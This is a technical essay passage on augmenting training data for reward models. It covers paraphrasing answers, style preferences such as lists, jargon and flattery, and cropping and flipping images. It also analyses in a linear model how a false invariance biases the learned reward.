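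Consistency training does not seem to have this drawback when the program rewords the *instruction*. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines reward models that score a robot's behaviour against a written task. Training them to give the same score however the task was worded made them more consistent and more accurate. This makes sense, because the model has to judge the robot's behaviour, not the wording of the task. But the approach may not carry over to chat. In Wu and colleagues' preliminary experiments, paraphrasing prompts worked less well than paraphrasing answers.

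### Lost overfitting or lost signal?

The tied model was less accurate than the standard model on the original answers in all four categories. Wu and colleagues do not consider this a serious drawback, because a model can score well on the original benchmark by exploiting its quirks. At the extreme, a model that had memorised the benchmark would get every original pair right and every transformed pair wrong. They therefore treat accuracy on transformed answers as the better measure of quality, and the tied model was more accurate on those in three of the four categories. On this reading, the standard model's advantage on the original answers came from overfitting.

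The alternative is that the tied model no longer responds to differences in wording that people care about. The standard model was trained on HelpSteer2, not RewardBench, so its lead on the original answers more likely comes from something the two datasets share than from memorising the benchmark. That could be a quirk, such as a tendency for longer answers to win, or a real preference for clear writing.

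The pattern of losses slightly favours the second reading. Reasoning has the most obvious quirk, the boxed answers, but it lost the least accuracy, 1.7 points. Difficult chat lost 4.2 points and safety lost 5.7, and phrasing plausibly matters more in both than it does in a proof. This is weak evidence, because a model trained on open-ended conversations may never have learned to favour boxed answers. A better test would be to take the pairs that the standard model got right and the tied model got wrong, and ask people whether the winning answer was better for its content or its wording.

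Wu and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, or to choose examples for training a language model. Llama-3-70B rated the tied model's results better in up to 59% of comparisons. Language models often rate longer answers higher, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only answers of nearly equal length. The tied model won 58%, 57% and 52% of these comparisons in three settings. Each figure is based on 100 to 250 pairs, which gives a margin of error of 6 to 10 percentage points, so 52% can't be distinguished from a tie.

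Llama, which wrote the paraphrases, was also the judge. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that a language model judge can prefer an answer because its style resembles the judge's own. If training on Llama's paraphrases made the reward model favour Llama's phrasing, Llama might then have rewarded that phrasing. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but paraphrases can pass on preferences of the model that wrote them, even when their content is unrelated. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a language model that favoured dolphins paraphrased sentences that weren't about animals. A second model trained on those paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than one trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The effect was much smaller for elephants and wolves, and not significant for owls.

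### What people do when the wording changes

The lost accuracy was signal only if people care about wording when the meaning stays the same. Meier and colleagues tested this with single sentences. They prompted GPT-3.5 in several ways to paraphrase each sentence and kept the paraphrases that made the requested kind of change. Five students then ranked the paraphrases in each of the 80 resulting lists from best to worst.

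If only meaning mattered, the students would have had little basis for agreeing on an order. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's coefficient of concordance, was 0.52, where 1 means identical rankings and five people ranking at random would average 0.2. The average correlation between two students' rankings was therefore 0.40, so their preferences overlapped only partly. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step produced the requested change most often, but the students preferred the paraphrases it wrote after seeing a few examples, perhaps because these sounded more natural.

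*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the comparison that matters, because people judged answers to questions instead of ranking sentences as paraphrases. The study covered five features that language models tend to overuse. For each feature, people compared 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to add the feature, for example by turning a sentence into a list, and then rewrote the result to remove it. Raters saw the two rewrites rather than the original, so any side effects of rewriting should be similar in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vague answers themselves, because those questions required knowledge of language technology.

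| Feature added | How often people preferred it | How often reward models preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| List structure | About 90% | 89.5% |
| Flattery and agreement | About 50% | Slightly less often than people |
| Extra length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the models | About 61% |

If people valued only the meaning and the rewrites preserved it, every figure in the middle column would be near 50%, but only the figure for flattery is. Some of the rewrites also changed the content. A vague answer leaves out specifics, and in one of the researchers' examples, the longer version of a sentence about exercise adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day. List structure is the closest to a pure change of style, and people very strongly preferred it.

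We can estimate how strong the preference is by correcting for the majority vote, which exaggerates it. Suppose each rater independently prefers the list with the same probability $p$ in every pair. The list then wins the vote with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$, which is about 90% when $p$ is 80%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a $p$ of 80% means the list version scores 1.4 higher. In the earlier example of two answers that score 2.0 and 1.2, turning only the worse one into a list would raise its score to 2.6 and put it ahead.

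The raters often disagreed about individual pairs. If a unanimous verdict counts as 100% and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds, agreement averaged 80.7% for structure, 74.1% for flattery and 71.9% for length. Three raters choosing at random would average 75%. The raters disliked padding overall, but their verdict on any particular pair was largely noise, so a reward model that disagrees with it may not be wrong.

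People's choices looked quite different in the 2,500 pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers was structured, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% in the controlled pairs. This is probably because technical terms tend to appear in more knowledgeable answers. The labels don't separate a preference for knowledge from a preference for jargon, so a reward model trained on them may reward both.

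### How much should style count?

Many researchers respond to this problem by treating style as irrelevant. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) make this assumption explicit in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They divide the attributes of an answer into causal ones, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. They assume that the true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes, so two answers with the same causal attributes deserve the same score even if they differ in length or formatting.

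They use this assumption without having to list the spurious attributes. Their program pairs two answers with an unrelated question that neither answers, and labels the result a tie. If the reward model still scores one answer higher, it must be responding to something other than how well the answer addresses the question. Training on these ties, together with pairs in which a language model had made one answer better or worse on a causal attribute, raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%.

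In the data from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the invariance assumption helps with length but does harm with jargon and list structure. A reward model that ignored a feature would choose each version half the time. For length, this would reduce the difference between the models' rates and people's from 26 percentage points to 16. For jargon, it would slightly increase the difference, because people dislike jargon and the models are already close to indifferent. For list structure, where the models match people almost exactly, it would create a difference of about 40 points.

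Reward models can be too sensitive to style, even though people are sensitive to it as well. One model reacts to the boxed answer format, which should hardly matter, but the models react too little to jargon. Score tying treats both cases alike because it reduces sensitivity to every change the paraphrasing program makes, whatever people think of the change.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried correcting each feature separately by adding training pairs in which the worse answer had also been given the unwanted feature. This teaches the reward model to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. Treating length, jargon and vagueness together cut the models' preference for longer answers from 60.1% to 45.2%, and for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the rate for people. When they did the same for list structure, disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. That increase is within the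 margin of error, but it is in the expected direction, since the models had no excess preference for lists to correct.

How sensitive a reward model should be to style also depends on who is reading. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, searched seven preference datasets for recurring differences between paired answers and estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length. Informal language raised that chance by 7 percentage points among Reddit users, while a neutral, formal tone raised it by 9 points in PRISM, a collection of conversations about values. These are correlations, so some other property of the answers may explain them. But if the estimates are even roughly right, making an answer more formal would improve it for one audience and make it worse for another.

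### Which rewrites are safe

Whether a rewrite is safe depends on what people are judging.

Factual answers can be reworded the most without affecting preferences. Someone who asks when the last train leaves wants the time, and "The last train is at 23:40" is as good as "The final train leaves at 23:40". Synonyms and changes of word order are usually safe enough even for score tying. Rewording can cause errors when it changes small words that carry facts, such as "not", "only" and "most", or replaces technical terms that have no exact synonym. A language model can also correct mistakes as it paraphrases. If the losing answer says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the model might change it to Canberra, and the copied label would then penalize a true statement. Comparing the numbers, names and negations before and after the rewrite would catch many of these errors.

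**Code** is easier to check than prose, because a trainer can run the same tests on the original and the rewrite to confirm that they behave alike. Renaming variables or removing spaces is safe if the rater preferred one program because it works and the other does not. If both programs work and the rater chose the more readable one, the same rewrite removes the reason for the choice. Wu and colleagues use an automatic tool that compresses programs and expect it to make both programs in a pair equally ugly, but in their own example it does not. The better program is a single line and hardly changes, while the worse one shrinks from two lines to one, in which the letter A stands both for a list and for each item in it. The label still holds because the worse program loses more readability, but in another pair the better program might be the longer one.

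**Requested formats** are part of the task. If a user asks for one word, two terms or a table, a rewrite is safe only if it still complies. The paraphraser therefore needs the request as input, but the prompt Wu and colleagues gave Llama includes only the text to paraphrase. A program can easily check whether a rewrite meets some requests, such as a word limit. If the user hasn't asked for a format, moving a final answer from a box to a heading is probably harmless, but adding or removing lists is not. The controlled pairs showed a preference for lists, and Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold text were associated with a 19-point higher chance of winning on LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots.

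Expressed uncertainty is part of an answer's content, though it can look like style. "This mushroom is probably edible" and "This mushroom is edible" differ by one adverb, but a reader who treats them alike could die. A rewrite can move "probably" within the sentence, but it should not delete it or replace it with "possibly". Deleting the hedges from both answers in a pair is no safer, because raters may have preferred one answer for its honesty about uncertainty.

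Raters are an unreliable guide to how answers should express uncertainty. In HH-RLHF, another dataset that Movva and colleagues examined, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question were 14 percentage points less likely to be preferred. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* reports that an answer's assertiveness skews how many errors people perceive in it. A trainer might therefore want to override the raters here, as with the framing effects discussed earlier. Tying the scores of hedged and confident versions would be the wrong method, since the reward model would then ignore whether the confidence was justified.

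Tone is safe to change only if it played no part in the judgment, or if the change is too small to notice. Suppose a rater preferred one of two answers to a tax question because its figures were right. A program can make both answers equally formal and keep the label, since the figures are still right. Training the reward model to give the formal and casual versions of an answer the same score is riskier, because the results from Reddit and PRISM suggest that readers often care which they get. If the rater preferred an answer because it was kind, even the original label may no longer hold after the program makes both answers equally stiff.

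**Poetry** can rarely be reworded without harm. "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" has ten syllables in a regular beat. "Should I liken you to a day in summer?" asks the same question, but it has eleven syllables and loses the beat. A reward model that scored the two lines equally would not penalise that loss. The same applies to jokes, slogans and song lyrics. A program can safely modernise the spelling if no rhyme or pun depends on it, but it should not change the words or line breaks.

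## Cropping, flipping and recolouring images

Rewording an answer is safest when readers value it only for its facts. Similarly, altering an image is safest when raters use it only to see a situation, as when they judge a robot's behaviour through a camera. When raters compare two photographs or generated pictures, they are judging the pictures themselves.

Whether an alteration matters can therefore depend on what is being judged. Trimming 5% off the left side of a robot's camera view doesn't change whether the robot put the cup on the shelf. The same trim could ruin a group portrait by cutting through someone's face, or improve it by removing a stranger's elbow.

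### Small shifts of a camera view

Agents that learn directly from camera images tend to overfit. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, found that simulated robots performed worse when the network that processed their images was larger. Their method, DrQ, shifts each 84-by-84-pixel image at random. It pads every side with 4 pixels by repeating the outermost ones, then crops a random square of the original size. With these shifts, networks of all sizes performed about equally well.

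*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) compared ten alterations in a similar method called RAD. After 500,000 simulated steps, a walking robot scored 918 with augmentation and 42 without it. A running cheetah scored 728 with augmentation and 197 without it. Random cropping worked best on the walking task by a large margin.

A crop hides the border of an image and moves the rest within the frame. Laskin and colleagues tested these two effects separately and found that the movement produced the benefit, while the hiding made little difference. Hiding can remove something a judgment depends on, but a trainer can avoid this by placing the whole image at a random position in a slightly larger frame.

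Kostrikov and colleagues also defined which alterations are safe for this purpose. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total future reward that an agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards counting for less. An alteration $f$ with settings $\nu$, such as the direction and distance of a shift, is *optimality invariant* if

$$Q(s,a) = Q(f(s,\nu),a) \quad \text{for every } s, a \text{ and } \nu$$

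Every action must have the same value in the altered image as in the original. This is stricter than preserving the optimal policy, which only requires the best action to stay the best. DrQ relies on this condition when it averages the predicted value over two shifted copies of an image to give the network a less noisy target.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers random cropping to meet this condition in most robot control environments. But the condition is about a task's reward, so it applies to human preferences only if raters judge by that reward.

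### Edges, colours and directions

The condition fails if the goal lies at the edge of the image. If a goal marker fills only the last three columns of pixels on the right, two of the nine possible horizontal positions in DrQ's shifts remove it completely. RAD crops an 84-pixel square from a 100-pixel square, and 14 of the 17 possible horizontal positions remove the marker.

Flips, rotations and colour changes can do more damage. Laskin and colleagues trained agents on 100 levels of three video games and tested them on unseen levels. The table shows scores averaged over three runs.

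| Alteration | BigFish | StarPilot | Jumper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 18.0 | 5.2 |
| Crop | 5.4 | 20.3 | 5.1 |
| Flip | 2.3 | 13.1 | 5.2 |
| Rotation | 1.9 | 9.7 | 5.7 |
| Greyscale | 1.5 | 10.6 | 5.2 |
| Random colour changes | 1.0 | 15.0 | 6.1 |

A low score does not prove that an alteration changed the reward, since the alteration may only have made the images harder to learn from. With 200 training levels, flips, greyscale and colour changes no longer lowered the score on StarPilot, though they did on BigFish. But flips and rotations are a problem because the program alters the image and not the action. In a mirrored image, the action "move right" takes the player to the left. *rQdia* (2025) gives a similar example, in which rotating the image may change the reward for an agent that earns it by moving right.

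Whether colour matters depends on the task. When Laskin and colleagues tested agents on unfamiliar styles of background and character in a modified version of the game CoinRun, random colour changes helped more than crops did. But if a robot has to pick up the red block and leave the green one, converting the images to greyscale may remove the only difference between success and failure.

An alteration that would be safe for an image alone can be unsafe when the image comes with an instruction. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a system that learns to locate the part of an image that an instruction has changed. The training program flipped half of the images but left the instructions unchanged. About 5.7% of the samples had instructions with words like "left" and "right", so about 2.9% could end up with an instruction that named the wrong side. The fix was to skip the flip for all samples with such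 words. *Augment the Pairs* (2023) does the same for image captions, and also leaves the colours unchanged when a caption mentions one.

A list of forbidden words misses what the text only implies. "Pick the ripe tomatoes" contains no colour word, but a greyscale image may not show which tomatoes are ripe.

The alternative is to change everything else along with the image, as in the covariant augmentations described earlier. *Green-VLA* (2026) mirrors recordings of a two-armed robot by flipping the images, swapping the two wrist cameras, swapping and reversing the joint movements, and exchanging "left" and "right" in the instructions. *REKI* (2026) similarly mirrors images, states and actions, and starts the prompt with a label that marks the sample as mirrored. Such a label could help with tasks that have no valid mirror image, such as tightening an ordinary screw, which appears to tighten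 anticlockwise in a mirrored video.

### Reward models that watch through a camera

The methods above train agents with rewards that come from the task. In *State Augmentation Based Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Kambhampati applied score tying to a reward model that learns from preferences between image sequences. They reasoned that the parts of an image that change when the agent acts are likely to matter and that the rest may be irrelevant, so their program alters only the parts that stayed still. The method improved on PEBBLE in all three tasks they tried.

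The problem is that goals often stay in one place. In one of the tasks, a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole that never moves, so a reward model can learn to judge progress from the object's position alone. If the hole's position varied, the model would need to use that position, but score tying would train the model to ignore it. The full paper, *A State Augmentation based approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2023), leaves domain-specific alterations to future work.

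Image augmentation may also add less than other uses of unlabelled data. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained their reward model to predict what happens after each action. They compared this with an extra training task based on image augmentation, and concluded that the improvement came specifically from learning how the environment behaves. All the preferences came from simulated teachers.

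Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *AnyviewMeter* that the predictions of reward models for robots can change with the camera's viewpoint, or when something blocks the view, even though the state of the task is the same. They tell the model where the camera is instead of training it to ignore the viewpoint. In a task where a robot picks up a cube, this reduced the error under a changed field of view by about 21% compared with ordinary fine-tuning on images.

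Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, try to separate visual changes that matter to the task from those that don't before calculating any reward. On 12 simulated manipulation tasks, agents trained with their reward succeeded 94.3% of the time. The next best learned reward reached 65.2%, and agents without a learned reward reached 56.8%. Two older video-based rewards did worse than no learned reward, at 39.9% and 13.1%. Every agent trained on randomly shifted images, so shifting the agent's images evidently doesn't compensate for a poor reward. The methods also differed in their training videos and how they calculated the reward, so the gap doesn't measure the value of ignoring irrelevant visual changes.

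Other tests found more robustness. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that reward models for robots stayed fairly accurate on images with mild random noise. *RARM* (2026) describes a test in which a reward model estimated a robot's progress in a video with added glare, a green tint, a black box over part of the image, or a distorted perspective. The estimates rose almost steadily each time. But the test used a single recording of a successful attempt, so a model that reported steady progress for any video would also have passed. A better test would include failed attempts, to check that the model still detects failure when the images are altered.

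Even when the situation is unchanged, the black box can hide the detail that the preference depends on. If the box covers the robot's gripper, a successful grasp and a failed one may look identical, like the two sentences about kidney beans after the program deleted a word. Score tying would then push success and failure towards the same score.

### What people think of crops

When people judge the picture itself, cropping can make it better or worse. The most detailed evidence comes from *CropReward* (Sheng, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which introduces CropBench, a benchmark built from 510 general photographs and 509 portraits. Fourteen AI models, ten specialised for cropping and four general-purpose, each cropped every photograph in the way they predicted would look best. Including the original, this gave 15 versions and 105 possible pairs per photograph, or 106,995 pairs in total.

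Twenty graduate students who specialise in image aesthetics judged the pairs. They saw the original photograph and two versions of it, and could prefer either version or call them equivalent. Five AI models had already voted on each pair, and how much they agreed determined whether two, four or six people judged it. The students did not see these votes. If the people judging a pair disagreed, another person reviewed it, and the majority decided.

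To turn these verdicts into scores, Sheng and colleagues used a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{Z}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\, e^{(u_A+u_B)/2}}{Z}$$

$Z$ makes the three probabilities add up to 1, and $\nu$ sets how common ties are. If $\nu$ is 0.1, two versions with equal scores tie 9% of the time. If their scores differ by 0.8, the better version wins 63% of the time, loses 28% of the time and ties 8% of the time. The original photograph always has a score of zero, so a crop's score is positive if people liked it more than the original and negative if they liked it less.

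Several of the cropping models scored below zero on average, which means their crops tended to make the photographs worse. Even the best models sometimes produced crops that people liked less than the original. How much of the image a model kept did not determine how good its crops were. GPT-5.5 had the highest average score and kept about 72% of the area, while A2-RL kept about 86% and scored lower.

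For photographs, CropBench is strong evidence against score tying's assumption that every crop is as good as its original. If the assumption were true, people would have called most pairs equivalent. However, two features of the study probably affect the size of the effect.

First, Sheng and colleagues chose photographs that cropping could improve. An AI model and three experts rejected about half of the candidates, including those that were already well composed. Crops of ordinary photographs would probably do worse against the originals. Second, the crops were meant to improve the photographs. Data augmentation normally uses random crops, which would presumably cut through faces and remove subjects more often.

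CropBench compares versions of the same photograph, so it also doesn't directly test label copying. A direct test would compare crops of different photographs to see whether the original winner still wins. That is doubtful for close pairs, since cropping raised some scores and lowered others.

### Can image reward models detect the difference?

Sheng and colleagues trained their reward model, CropReward, on 819 of the photographs and tested it on the other 200. They also tested existing reward models, including ImageReward and HPSv3, which predict what people like in generated images, and EditReward, which scores edited images. For comparison, they measured how much each crop overlapped with crops drawn by three experts. The table shows how often each method predicted people's judgement of a pair, and how often the version it ranked highest of the 15 was also people's favourite.

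| Method | Pairs: general | Pairs: portraits | Favourite: general | Favourite: portraits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CropReward | 76.1% | 77.7% | 30% | 32% |
| Overlap with experts' crops | 71.4% | 72.1% | 21% | 23% |
| EditReward | 58.1% | 62.5% | 7% | 10% |
| ImageReward | 56.0% | 57.8% | 3% | 5% |
| HPSv3 | 55.5% | 58.6% | 6% | 6% |

The accuracy on pairs is three-way, because a method has to predict a win for either version or a tie, so it is not directly comparable with ordinary accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. One aesthetic model in the study predicted 48.6% of the verdicts, even though its scores for general photographs had almost no correlation with people's (−0.008). Compared with that model, ImageReward and HPSv3 were only slightly better than guessing on pairs. They were no better than guessing at finding the favourite among 15 versions, which a random choice gets right 6.7% of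 the time.

CropReward had the advantage of training on the same kind of data, but it also did well on a separate collection of crop comparisons, where it was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 56.1% for ImageReward.

Much of CropReward's accuracy depended on having the original photograph as input alongside the crop. Without the original, the rank correlation between its scores and people's fell from 0.76 to 0.61 for general photographs and from 0.79 to 0.62 for portraits. The people who judged the crops had also seen the original, so they knew what was missing. Someone who sees only the crop may not notice that anything was removed. CropBench may therefore exaggerate how much people would mind a crop in everyday use.

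People also disagree about what to keep. *BayesCrop* (Lee, Sureddi and colleagues, 2026) uses data in which viewers marked the important parts of video frames. Viewers chose different subjects, positions and sizes, so the paper represents each frame's crop preferences as two clusters instead of one best crop. If half of the viewers care about the singer and half about the guitarist, a crop that keeps only the singer improves the frame for one group and makes it worse for the other, which a single score would hide.

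### Higher averages that hide losses

In image classification, average accuracy can hide the harm that augmentation does to some classes. *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) reported that random crops raise a classifier's average accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but lower it sharply for some classes. Accuracy on barn spiders fell from 68% to 46%. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) had already reported that random crops hurt 12.3% of the classes.

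Balestriero and colleagues proved that if an augmentation changes the correct label for some images, a model that fits the augmented training data perfectly must be wrong about some inputs. They also found that how far an image can be cropped before its label changes depends on its class. But changed labels can't fully explain why augmentation helps some classes and hurts others, because weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small and never alters an image, had the same uneven effect.

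Later work found that ambiguous labels accounted for much of the harm. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis with labels that allow several correct answers per image. For the 50 classes that had seemed worst affected, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 5% to 1%. With the new labels, accuracy on barn spiders was highest under the strongest crops.

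Some of the harm was real, though, and it could affect a different class from the one the crops misrepresented. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel. The program still labels it "car", so the model learns to label pictures of wheels "car" too. Cropping the wheel pictures less tightly does not help, because the error comes from the car pictures. When Kirichenko and colleagues adjusted the crops for the classes causing the confusion, accuracy on the affected classes improved by 2.5%.

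The same could happen with preferences. Suppose raters prefer a street portrait to a landscape, and a random crop of the portrait shows only the wall behind the person. If the trainer copies the original label to the crop, the reward model is trained to prefer a picture of a wall to the landscape. Average accuracy may still go up if most crops are harmless, so a trainer should also check accuracy separately for portraits, landscapes and other types of picture.

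### What has to be irrelevant

CropBench covers only cropping, but other alterations can also change what people value in a picture. Mirroring makes writing hard to read. It can also divide opinion on a portrait, since the person in it may prefer the mirrored version they are used to seeing, while their friends prefer the original. Converting a photo to greyscale may improve a portrait but spoil a sunset. Blur can improve a distracting background but would make most faces look worse.

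The table lists what must have no bearing on the judgment for each alteration to be safe.

| Alteration | In a camera view | In a picture that people judge |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by a few pixels | Anything at the very edge, and exact positions in the frame | Exact placement of the subject |
| Crop | Everything outside the crop | Everything outside the crop, and the composition |
| Mirroring | Left and right, unless actions and instructions change too | Writing, familiar faces and places, and the direction of the composition |
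| Rotation | Which way is up, and the direction of movement | The horizon and the balance of the picture |
| Colour change or greyscale | Colours that identify an object or show its condition | Mood, realism and how well the colours go together |
| Blur or noise | Details too fine to survive | Sharpness and texture |
| Covering a patch | Everything under the patch | Everything under the patch, and the look of the patch itself |

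These conditions are enough for score tying. Label copying can sometimes work under weaker conditions, as with the quotation marks around both answers. Adding faint noise to two similar portraits will probably make both slightly worse without changing which one people prefer. Converting images to greyscale is riskier, even for label copying. If people preferred a photograph of a sunset to one of a bridge because of the sunset's colours, they may well prefer the bridge once both are grey.

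## How a false invariance distorts the learned reward

Trainers sometimes use an augmentation that changes what people prefer, usually without realizing that it does. For a simple reward model, we can calculate exactly how this distorts the learned reward, and when the distortion is worth accepting in exchange for needing fewer labels.

### Score tying in a linear model

Suppose a list of numbers $x$, called *features*, describes each answer, and the rater's true score is a weighted sum of them, $w^* \cdot x$. The reward model also computes a weighted sum, $w \cdot x$. It has to learn the weights from ratings, each of which is the true score plus random noise. An augmentation changes the features from $x$ to $x + \Delta$. With unlimited ratings, score tying picks the weights that minimise

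$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w \cdot x - w^* \cdot x)^2\big] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\big[(w \cdot \Delta)^2\big]$$

The first term is the error in predicting the true score. The second is the penalty, since $w \cdot \Delta$ is the difference between the copy's score and the original's. Let $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ be the second-moment matrix of the features, and let $D = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top]$ be that of the changes. Setting the gradient to zero gives $\Sigma(w - w^*) + \lambda D w = 0$, so

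$$w = (\Sigma + \lambda D)^{-1}\Sigma w^*$$

Yang and colleagues derive the same formula for the average weights in regression with a consistency penalty. If there is only one feature, with mean square $s^2$, and the augmentation changes it by a mean square of $d^2$, the formula becomes

$$w = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \lambda d^2}\, w^*$$

Neither formula depends on the number of ratings, so more ratings average out the noise but the learned weight still converges to a value that is too small. At a fixed $\lambda$, the bias disappears only if $Dw^* = 0$, meaning the augmentation never changes the true score. This is the equal-scores claim, the strictest of the five ways to preserve a preference.

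The last layer of a reward model is usually linear, even though the network as a whole is not, so the formula describes the penalty's effect on that layer if the earlier layers stay fixed. In practice, training changes those layers too. The network might learn to use a different feature that the augmentation doesn't change, or it might stop computing the penalised feature.

### Losing half the weight on courtesy

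Suppose answers have two independent features, correctness and courtesy, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their true weights are 1 and 0.5. A paraphrasing program leaves correctness alone but changes courtesy, with a mean squared change of 0.1, so a typical paraphrase moves the true score by only about 0.16. With $\lambda = 10$, the penalty multiplies the weight on courtesy by $1/(1 + 10 \times 0.1) = 1/2$, reducing it to 0.25.

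| Answer | Correctness | Courtesy | True score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would choose the courteous answer 62% of the time, but the reward model scores the correct one higher. This reversal happens at any $\lambda$ above 5. At $\lambda = 10$, the model reverses a pair whenever one answer's lead in correctness is between a quarter and a half of the other's lead in courtesy. Such pairs are uncommon. If the features are normally distributed, the learned and true scores rank about 93% of random pairs the same way, so a benchmark might show only a small loss of accuracy, like the one in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

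$D$ depends on the size of the changes, not their direction. A program that makes every answer less courteous by 0.32 has the same $D$ and also halves the weight. Label copying would be harmless in that case, as it was for the quotation marks.

When features are correlated, the penalty also distorts the weights on features that the program never touched. Suppose that correctness and courtesy have a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because careful writers are good at both. At $\lambda = 10$, the weight on courtesy falls to 0.20 and the weight on correctness rises to 1.18. As $\lambda$ becomes very large, the weight on courtesy goes to zero, and correctness takes over whatever part of courtesy it can predict:

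$$w_{\text{correctness}} = 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.3$$

The model now overvalues correctness by 30%. This is a sensible correction for typical answers, because a correct answer is probably courteous too. But a correct, rude answer gets credit for courtesy it lacks. For example, an answer with correctness 2 and courtesy −2 has a true score of 1.0 but a learned score of 2.6.

### Why a slightly false invariance can still help

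The calculation so far assumed unlimited ratings. With few ratings, the learned weights also contain random error, and the penalty reduces it. Statisticians call the random part of the error *variance* and the systematic part *bias*. If the noise in each rating has variance $\sigma^2$ and there are $N$ ratings, Yang and colleagues' formulas give the following expected squared error from courtesy when the features are independent:

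$$\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\, q^2}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{0.25\,(1-q)^2}_{\text{bias}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1 + 0.1\lambda}$$

Here $q$ is the fraction of the weight that survives. Setting $\sigma^2 = 1$ gives the figures below.

| Number of ratings | Error without penalty | Error with λ = 10 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.104 | 6.7 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.065 | 0.4 |
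| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.063 | 0.004 |

With six ratings, the false invariance reduces the error by more than a third, even though it halves the weight on courtesy. With 100, it makes the error over six times larger. For a single feature, the best value of $\lambda$ is

$$\lambda_{\text{best}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N\,(w^*)^2 d^2}$$

This is always above zero, so in this model some small penalty reduces the expected error no matter how false the invariance is. Ridge regression, which simply penalizes large weights, has the same property. The consistency penalty is better than ridge only if it mostly shrinks weights that should be small.

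For several features, Yang and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by minimising upper bounds on the bias and variance. Their $\lambda$ falls more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, but the error still goes to zero as labels accumulate. Copying ratings to altered items does not guarantee this. If the changes are random and unrelated to the original features, training equally on each rating and one copy has the same effect as score tying with $\lambda = 1/2$. In the courtesy example, the weight would be 0.48 instead of 0.5, however many ratings there were. That effect is much milder than that of a penalty with $\lambda = 10$, but the trainer can reduce it only by giving the copies less weight in training.

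Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, extend this analysis to networks in which only the last layer learns. They also find that augmentation penalizes each direction in proportion to how much it varies the features along that direction. In their analysis, when the network's features cannot represent the true function, augmentation can greatly reduce the variance, and it does not always raise the bias. This makes the defence of imperfect augmentation stronger than the courtesy example suggests, because real reward models probably can't represent human preferences exactly.

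Yang and colleagues found the expected rise and fall in accuracy when they trained an image classifier on 10,000 labelled photographs from 100 classes. Accuracy was 62.8% without augmentation, 70.6% with $\lambda = 5$ and 68.7% with $\lambda = 20$. Label copying reached 69.4%. Increasing the number of alterations applied to each photograph from one to ten lowered the consistency method's accuracy from 70.7% to 69.0% (at $\lambda = 10$), but raised label copying's accuracy from 68.6% to 69.7%. They believe that the heavier alterations changed some of the correct labels, so the penalty enforced agreement where there should have been none.

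*The geometry of invariant learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) proves bounds with a similar trade-off. Small alterations keep the data realistic but do little to prevent overfitting, while large ones do more to prevent it but add bias. The paper measures an alteration's size by how far it can move the input, which suits small rotations of clothing photographs better than edits to text.

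### What exact invariance costs

No model, linear or not, can avoid the bias if the trainer demands exact invariance. An invariant model has to give the same output for every version of an item that the alterations can produce. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) uses this to put an upper limit on accuracy. In each group of versions, the model can be right at most as often as the most common correct label occurs.

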